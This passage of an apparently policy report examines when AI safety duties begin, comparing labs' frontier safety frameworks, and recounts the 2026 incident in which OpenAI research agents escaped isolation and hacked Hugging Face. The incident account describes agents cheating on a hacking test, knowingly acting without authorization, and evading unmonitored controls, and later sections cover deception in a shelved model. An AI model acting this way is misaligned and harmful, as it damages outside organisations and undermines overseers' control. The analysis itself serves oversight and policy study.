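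In November 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Rome's civil court annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator in February 2024, when that regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. The judge explicitly did not decide when the use of personal data is connected to an offer of services.

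The court therefore never ruled on the research preview argument. Before the court had published its reasons, Cross-Border Data Forum thought the findings against OpenAI were difficult to contest on the merits and that an appeal was a real possibility. The authority has removed the decision from its website, "temporarily" according to Garante Privacy. The decision no longer has legal force, but its reasoning remains a useful, detailed example of how a regulator can treat the label.

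The court's approach may also leave a gap in enforcement during the period when developers use such labels. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, doubts that the Irish regulator can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base in Ireland. If that is right, a developer could launch a preview from outside the EU and open a European office once the preview succeeds. Its duty would have begun on the first day, but nobody could then punish it for breaches that ended before the office opened.

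### An honest warning, chosen by the developer

The best argument for the label is that it is often true. ChatGPT did make things up, and a warning was better than none. Developers also learn things from real users that they would not learn from their own staff. ForkLog reported that, at ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said its experience with earlier released models had helped it reduce unreliable answers, and that it wanted feedback to find new risks. A developer that has promised little can also withdraw a bad system with less embarrassment, and may do so sooner.

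The argument from learning applies to limited use, but developers put the label on systems of any size. They choose it themselves, and it has no agreed criteria or expiry date. They can also use it as a reason to delay documentation, as when Google left Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card for weeks while calling it experimental. The word "research" also doesn't reliably separate research systems from products within a company. OpenAI lists launches such as GPT-6.1 Terra in its website's research index with the tag "Product".

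The "research preview" label is worth keeping as a warning to users, but it is poor evidence that a system is exempt from safety obligations, especially under EU law, where even a free product can count as placed on the market.

### Four ways to tell whether it is still research

An outsider can judge whether a system is still research by who can use it, whether they pay, how many there are, and what they rely on it for, whatever it is called.

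| System | Who could use it | Did users pay? | How many | What they could rely on it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica demo, November 2022 | Anyone online | No | Not published | Summaries of research |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved applicants, until the leak | No | Unknown after the leak | Experiments on the model itself |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | The general public | Some did | 1.8 million a month in Italy alone | Writing, coding, answers to questions |
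| Operator, January 2025 | US subscribers to one plan | Yes | Not published | Orders and bookings on real websites |

LLaMA looks most like research, at least for its first week. ChatGPT and Operator look like products. Galactica falls in between, because anyone could use it but hardly anyone had time to start relying on it.

Each of these signs can mislead. Payment is good evidence that a system is a product, but its absence proves little, as ChatGPT's first two months show. The identity of the users can also mislead. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free access to its models for selected academics, starting with 10,000 participants (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*). Everyone in that program is a researcher and nobody pays, but OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to the public. The test has to cover everyone who uses a system, including people outside the program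 that a developer chooses to describe.

Numbers help most when the developer commits to them in advance. A study needs only enough participants to answer its question, so a developer running one should be able to state a participant limit and an end date. A developer that keeps raising the limit because demand is strong is probably building a customer base.

Reliance matters most, because people get hurt when they act on what a system produces, but it is the hardest of the four to observe. Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as whether the developer advertises the system for particular jobs, whether it promises that the service will stay up, and whether other companies have built the system into their products. If customers' work would stop were the developer to switch the system off tonight, the research stage is over. A reasonable rule would treat a system as a product once people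 rely on it for real work, and would count payment or mass use as sufficient evidence that they do.

Suppose the developer of Model M calls its July release to 50 firms a research preview. If 40 of the firms only try the model on old records and the other ten let it answer their customers, the label fits only the 40. By September, when the public can buy access, the label no longer fits any user. The developer's own engineers have used Model M for their daily work since May, so by the test of reliance it stopped being research two months before any of the 50 firms got access, even though the engineers are few and pay nothing.

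## Do companies' safety commitments begin at training or at deployment?

Between January and July, nobody outside the developer uses Model M. Laws cover part of that period, but developers wrote the most detailed rules for it themselves. The early versions of these rules applied during training, and companies promised to stop if they could not make a model safe. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, now describes checks that begin during training, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

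In almost all of these policies, the trigger is the developer's own judgment that a model has reached some level of danger. Outsiders can't see that judgment the way they can see a release, so they have trouble holding a developer to the duties that come before release.

### The Seoul commitments: a promise not to develop

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The UK government had outlined the central idea the year before, suggesting that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular protections at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections were not in place.

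The duties in the Seoul text start at different points. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

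This last promise covers developing a model as well as deploying it, so a company could break it without releasing anything. But a developer learns that a model is too dangerous mainly by testing it, and the Seoul text leaves testing during training to the developer's discretion. A company that tests only finished models will find out that one is too dangerous only after developing it, which it promised not to do. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and there is no penalty for getting this wrong.

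The signatories were to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) reaffirmed its commitments in a progress update for that summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, and assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also notes that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in reporting requirements, which gives regulators a reason to care how a company words its triggers.

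METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and schedules for testing during training, before deployment and afterwards among the elements the policies share. How firmly companies commit to these elements varies a lot, and the revisions to a single policy show this most clearly.

### Anthropic until 2025: no training without safeguards

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, eight months before the AI Seoul Summit. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with required controls. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put those controls in place.

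The testing schedule was also tied to training. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. A test could therefore fall due in the middle of a training run, even if no product was close to release. Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where its tests gave a warning and the point where a model became dangerous, because a model keeps improving between tests.

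Anthropic (2026) reports that it ran one round of tests three days late and did not design the tests in one domain around the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six, on the grounds that frequent deadlines had crowded out better testing. It also dropped the fixed buffer, because nobody could yet predict with confidence how large one should be. It retained the central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

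By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy had two separate standards for models that reached a dangerous level of capability:

- **The Security Standard** covered theft of the weights. Anthropic needed it as soon as a model reached the relevant threshold, because a thief can steal a model that nobody has released.
- **The Deployment Standard** covered misuse, so it mattered only once people were using the model. General access required safeguards that had survived intensive red teaming. For internal use and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring.

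In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed interim measures if the safeguards were not ready, provided those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It imposed stronger restrictions only if the interim measures failed. These restrictions still included pausing the training of any model at least as capable as the one that needed better security.

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the 2024 revision, describes the procedure. Staff wrote a report arguing that a model was still far enough from a threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument was good enough.

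This arrangement works only if someone can tell when a model reaches a threshold, which was getting difficult by early 2026. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

### Version 3.0 and the argument about rivals

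Two weeks later, on February 24, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on every frontier developer. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models, which might leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

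Some promises to delay did survive, in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
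- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything.

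A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. A model that was very dangerous in biology but did not meet this definition would not trigger either promise to delay, although Anthropic separately plans to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse.

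Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable, but he took it as a sign that methods for managing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without hard thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Another objection is that a company is most tempted to continue when rivals are racing ahead, so a promise to stop that makes an exception for races gives little protection when it matters most.

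Anthropic's reasoning is plausible. A pause by one of several close competitors might achieve very little, and the old promise might not have survived its first serious test. But this doesn't settle whether the default should be to delay or to proceed. Anthropic could have promised to delay unless it had good evidence that a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Instead, it promised to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or are all careful. Since companies know little about each other's unreleased models, they will usually lack evidence either way, and the default will apply. When developers are closely matched and their safeguards are uneven, as is roughly the case in 2026, the appendix requires no delay.

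Version 3.1 clarified in April that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the policy now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This has some value as a statement of intent, but Anthropic would be just as free to pause without a policy.

Anthropic added two duties in exchange. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of concrete goals and openly grade its progress toward them, though it describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It must also publish Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a whole and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger.

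### What Anthropic must publish about internal models

Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication and covers every model available to the public on that date.

Anthropic's report covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose two kinds of risk that significantly exceed those from models in earlier reports: high-stakes misalignment, such as a model sabotaging the research of the company that runs it, and the automation of research. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets this condition. Danger from chemical or biological weapons is not a reason to include an internal model, presumably because only staff can use the model.

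Six months is a long time in this field, so Anthropic must also publish an analysis of a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal deployment poses much greater risks, of the same two kinds, than any model it has publicly analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

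The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not on the first day of use. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so a company could use a model for months without making one and owe no analysis.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how the date of a company's determination affects its deadline. If the present rule had applied then, and Anthropic had made its determination on February 24, the first day of internal use, an analysis would have been due on March 26. If Anthropic had made the determination two weeks later, the analysis would have been due on April 9, two days after it published the system card.

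Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any resulting decisions. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve the report. Review by outside experts is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, or if the Trust asks for it. Anthropic also shares the full text with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

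These duties help outsiders learn about a dangerous model while it is still inside the company, but they come after the decision to use it. None of the publication deadlines requires Anthropic to wait before giving a new model to its staff.

### OpenAI's two levels

The *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, ties OpenAI's duties to two levels of capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

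The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published soon after the rewrite, works out what High requires in each area:

| Area in which the model is High | Duty once it reaches High | Further duty before large-scale internal use | Further duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls | None | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Probably safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards against misuse |
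| AI self-improvement | Security controls | None | None |

The critic had to write "probably" because the framework is ambiguous. One passage suggests that the duty to guard against misalignment may apply only if the model can also work by itself for long periods.

The last row is odd because High capability in self-improvement alone triggers only protection against theft. A model is High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would want to use such a model throughout the company, where it would have the most opportunity to interfere with the training of later models. The critic would have preferred the capability to trigger safeguards against misalignment as well.

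Even so, the critic considered the 2025 text a clear improvement. The 2023 version dealt mostly with misuse after release and had one sentence on a model acting against its developer's wishes. The 2025 version covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what such systems can do.

The main complaint was that OpenAI did not define success, and Astra's safeguards later lacked a pass mark for the same reason. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without them, as long as OpenAI stayed more protective than that developer and shared evidence of this. Anthropic adopted a broader exception of this kind ten months later.

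The 2025 text did not yet describe any safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them. This commitment is the closest thing in OpenAI's policy to Anthropic's old promise to stop training. It had no practical effect until Astra, for which OpenAI set conditions during development. The duty therefore began before release, but OpenAI decided what the duty required when the product was nearly finished.

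OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones. Its language about timing is loose, and release is the only firm starting point it offers. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development, but that its modeling of the severity and probability of harms informs evaluations "before deployment". It currently models the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control.

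### OpenAI's move toward training in 2026

The July break-in led OpenAI to pause some training and quickly change its rules. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond its current *Preparedness Framework*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework and would involve outside organizations. One new rule already applied in the research phase, requiring close monitoring, which takes about 20% extra computing, during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

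Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, as the aviation and nuclear power industries do, giving a full argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The requirement would apply earlier than any in the *Preparedness Framework*, where even the strictest duties begin only when a model reaches a capability threshold. But OpenAI called it an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make it a rule.

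On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

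During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and adds the same filters against weapons and hacking requests that the public version will have. For release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, publishes a system card and, for the most capable models, has outside organizations run tests.

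OpenAI draws the line between research and internal deployment at the edge of the isolated environment, so its research stage can include real work. The company gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would be internal deployment if judged by what the model was being used for. OpenAI's line is practical because engineers can check whether a model is connected to the company's code and messages more easily than they can decide what counts as real work. It also lets a developer do a lot of valuable work with a model before the first safety review between stages.

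It is also uncertain who conducts these reviews. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. Both bodies are internal to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the promised new *Preparedness Framework* yet. It is not among the posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page, and the November 18 document describes the company's practice without replacing the framework. The formal triggers still appear to be those of 2025. The stricter ones are in announcements that OpenAI could revise with another announcement.

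### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels. The company tests models regularly and sets alert thresholds below these levels, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches one. Under the third version, from September 2025, a model that has reached a relevant level needs a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before external launch. The same version extended these reviews to models that could greatly speed up AI research, requiring them before large-scale internal deployment. This covers part of the gap in OpenAI's table.

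In the previous version, from February 2025, Google, too, warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, Meta does not release a model that reaches the High level and stops developing one that reaches Critical. A model counts as Critical only if it uniquely enables a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the setting where it proposes to deploy the model. Even the duty to stop development therefore depends partly on a plan for release, and a model that Meta never planned to release would fit the definition poorly.

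The duties in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 are mostly tied to deployment. Before deploying a model, xAI wants it to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests on its tests and to lie in less than half of cases on an honesty benchmark. Outsiders with access to the tests can check these limits more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize", but the honesty limit would still allow a model that lies 45% of the time.

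### Who decides, and when

| Developer | Duty | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | Not develop or deploy the model | The company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | The company |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Secure the weights, or pause training as a last resort | A model reaches a capability threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Publish a Risk Report | Three to six months since the last one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust |
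| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Publish an analysis of an internal model | 30 days after determining that it is much riskier | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay development and deployment | A "highly capable" model, and evidence that rivals are behind or all careful | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Safeguards before deployment | A model reaches High | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
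| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Safeguards during development | A model reaches Critical | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, November 2026 account | Safety review | Leaving isolation, then release | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Approve a safety case | External launch, or some large internal deployments, after a model reaches a critical level | A corporate governance body |
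| Meta | Stop development | A model reaches Critical | Meta |
| xAI | Keep test scores within limits | Deployment | xAI |

Suppose Model M's developer follows Anthropic's version 3.4. Its engineers start using the model in May, which sets no deadline for an analysis. If the developer determines on June 10 that Model M could sabotage research far more effectively than any earlier model, it must publish an analysis by July 10, about when the 50 firms get access. If it hasn't made that determination by then, the next event certain to require an analysis is the public release in September, because access for 50 vetted firms may not count as public deployment. The engineers don't have to stop using Model M in the meantime in either case.

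If the developer follows OpenAI's rules and the June tests show High capability in cybersecurity, it needs security controls at once and safeguards against misuse before the 50 firms get access in July. It probably also needs safeguards against misalignment, but these should have been ready before the engineers began using the model on a large scale in May, and the tests did not take place until June. Under the November account, the developer would have had to review Model M's safety before the engineers could use it outside isolation, so it would have tested the model by April.

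If tests during training in March had shown Critical capability, OpenAI's rules would have required safeguards immediately, even for a model the developer never meant to sell. But OpenAI promises to publish its test results only for major deployments, so the public might not learn about the March finding until July or September.

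## What has gone wrong before models were released?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible had no users outside OpenAI, and the company had never planned to release it. The best-known arguments for guarding against harm before release were made in 2025 and were about what could happen.

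### How an unreleased model could do harm

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that some dangers to the public begin before a model is released, though it accepts that pre-release testing prevents many harms.

One risk before release is theft of the model's weights. METR notes that this risk is harder to reverse than the risk from using a model. A company can end the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but the weights can still be stolen after it stops training the model.

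Employees might also misuse a powerful model for personal or ideological reasons, and tests just before release come too late to prevent that. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR gives the examples of a model sabotaging research, copying its own weights off the company's machines, and persuading or coercing people to help it. Some of this could happen during training.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, describes how an unreleased model could affect later ones. If a company uses its best model for AI research and tests have missed that the model is misaligned, the model could pass the problem on when it writes training code, produces training data or grades the next model's answers. The company could then release a flawed model to the public, even if it never released the first one.

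Companies have their own reasons to prevent much of this, since stolen weights and sabotaged research would hurt them badly. But they bear only part of the harm if a thief builds a weapon or an agent damages another firm's servers. METR points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. It wants AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights before training even stronger models, and monitor what happens inside the company. METR asks developers to publish their policies for nonpublic models, but not everything about each model, because openness can weaken security.

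### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, which it calls Internal Model 1, was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reconstructs what the model's agents did. Each agent was a running copy of the model with its own task.

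| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents, although OpenAI meant them to work separately |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and an internal team notices both kinds of behavior |
| July 4–8 | Agents overload an internal service; security staff rebuild it, tests resume, and agents get online again |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
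| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and some looked for solutions on other companies' systems.

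Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and went ahead anyway, while others declined to take part.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into four accounts on four other services. At OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, though OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data to a public page.

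OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. Testers often do this to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI later measured how often models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI wasn't watching these tests closely. Its automated monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The managers who handled the July outage also did not understand the significance of the warning signs the internal team had seen in late May, six weeks before the break-in.

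### Disclosure, and which rules applied

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) took responsibility in a statement but gave only an outline of what had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. Hugging Face then published an in-depth report, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26. The security company CrowdStrike had helped validate the findings, and METR and the AI safety research organization Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behavior.

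A duty that begins at release could not have applied to Internal Model 1. A duty that begins with internal deployment might not have applied either, because OpenAI describes a model in training and testing and doesn't mention staff using it for real work. On Model M's calendar, the break-in would fall between January and April, before the engineers start using the model.

OpenAI planned to take the case to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under its Preparedness Framework. Its legal compliance document was harder to apply, because it covers internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The agents got around the controls on them, but a model under test may not count as deployed, even internally. Neither the July statement nor the August post cites a law requiring OpenAI to disclose the incident.

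### The first pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then cleared each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on August 18. Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards.

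Astra contributed to the slowdown, although it played no part in the break-in. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model and had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not announced a restart of the largest run when it began releasing Astra on September 3.

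OpenAI admitted in its August statement that it had not monitored all the runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and the July agents escaped during tests that it had left unmonitored. Monitoring selectively is a sensible way to save computing, but it depends on the company ranking the risks correctly.

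The stricter monitoring that OpenAI now requires also covers evaluations in which models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

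Monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model to get output rather than updating its weights. That is a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing, because training also includes updating the weights and some work needs no monitoring, so The Next Web's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is too high.

### A second escape, and safety cases for training

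In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had begun strengthening its isolation of research models weeks earlier, so the new controls were either incomplete or not good enough.

On September 28, around the time it announced this pause, OpenAI published its proposal for safety documentation during frontier training. Under the procedure described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the training team argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist,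 review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

The argument has to remain valid after training starts. If someone discovers a new vulnerability that might undermine it, the company should be ready to pause every affected run. A run should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

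The guidelines also address Apollo's worry about later models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. Without such records, that influence would remain even after developers quarantined the model.

A dissent report might have prevented the July incident if its author had asked why some evaluations ran without monitors. But OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A safety case that relied on that environment would have been wrong, however carefully the team wrote it. Everyone with a veto also works for the company that wants to continue training.

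### What has resumed

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced the restart on October 23. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that frontier training now takes place without internet access. It is unclear whether the restart included the largest run, on hold since August.

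OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defenses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such weaknesses in a planned exercise is better than finding them in an incident, but the results also suggest that the repaired environment may have others. METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that month.

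By November, OpenAI had added an automatic stop for any training job in which monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. But those 35 seconds start only when the order is given, and in July the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI noticed.

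On November 30, OpenAI proposed common rules so that no company would have to pause alone. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past agreed capability levels. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first level or the evidence a developer would need to pass.

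### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, testers saw more deception and the model had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

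Testing before release worked in this case. OpenAI found a problem and withheld the model from customers, at some commercial cost. But it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra before the tests or kept using it afterwards. Shelving a release does not end internal use, and a model that goes beyond its authorized tasks could do a lot of damage with access to the company's code. OpenAI did not describe the safety review it does before internal use until November, seven weeks after it shelved the release.

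### How common are such events?

The Hugging Face break-in shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. To estimate how often this happens, someone would also need to know how many training runs and tests developers carry out, and how many they monitor closely enough to notice an escape.

So far, developers have found more cases when they looked harder. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found similar breaches, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Next Web reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* reported that by late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

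The figure of 100 doesn't show how severe the incidents were. As of late July, OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and in some of the other cases agents had only read data from an account. The figure also doesn't show whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't look.

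Disclosure also depends partly on the victims. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and chose to publicize it. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, the public might have heard about it much later, or not at all.

Most of the known cases also come from tests of hacking ability, during which models exceeded their limits. They provide little evidence about ordinary office use, and none about how often thieves steal weights or employees misuse models. OpenAI described a somewhat different case in July. During an evaluation about training a small language model, an internal model looked for ways to act outside its isolated environment. Earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

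Outside investigators can reduce reliance on what companies choose to report. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed nonpublic evidence, although each company could approve which of that evidence appeared in the report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies what companies should publish about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Information about use would be most helpful for estimating incident rates if it included the number of runs, since ten escapes in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than ten in a million.

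## How does the risk assessment differ before and after release?

To estimate risk from a failure rate, such as ten escapes in a thousand runs, an assessor also has to know how many times the model will run, what it can access while running, and who is giving it instructions. All of these change when a developer releases the model, even if the weights stay the same.

### What to ask in each phase

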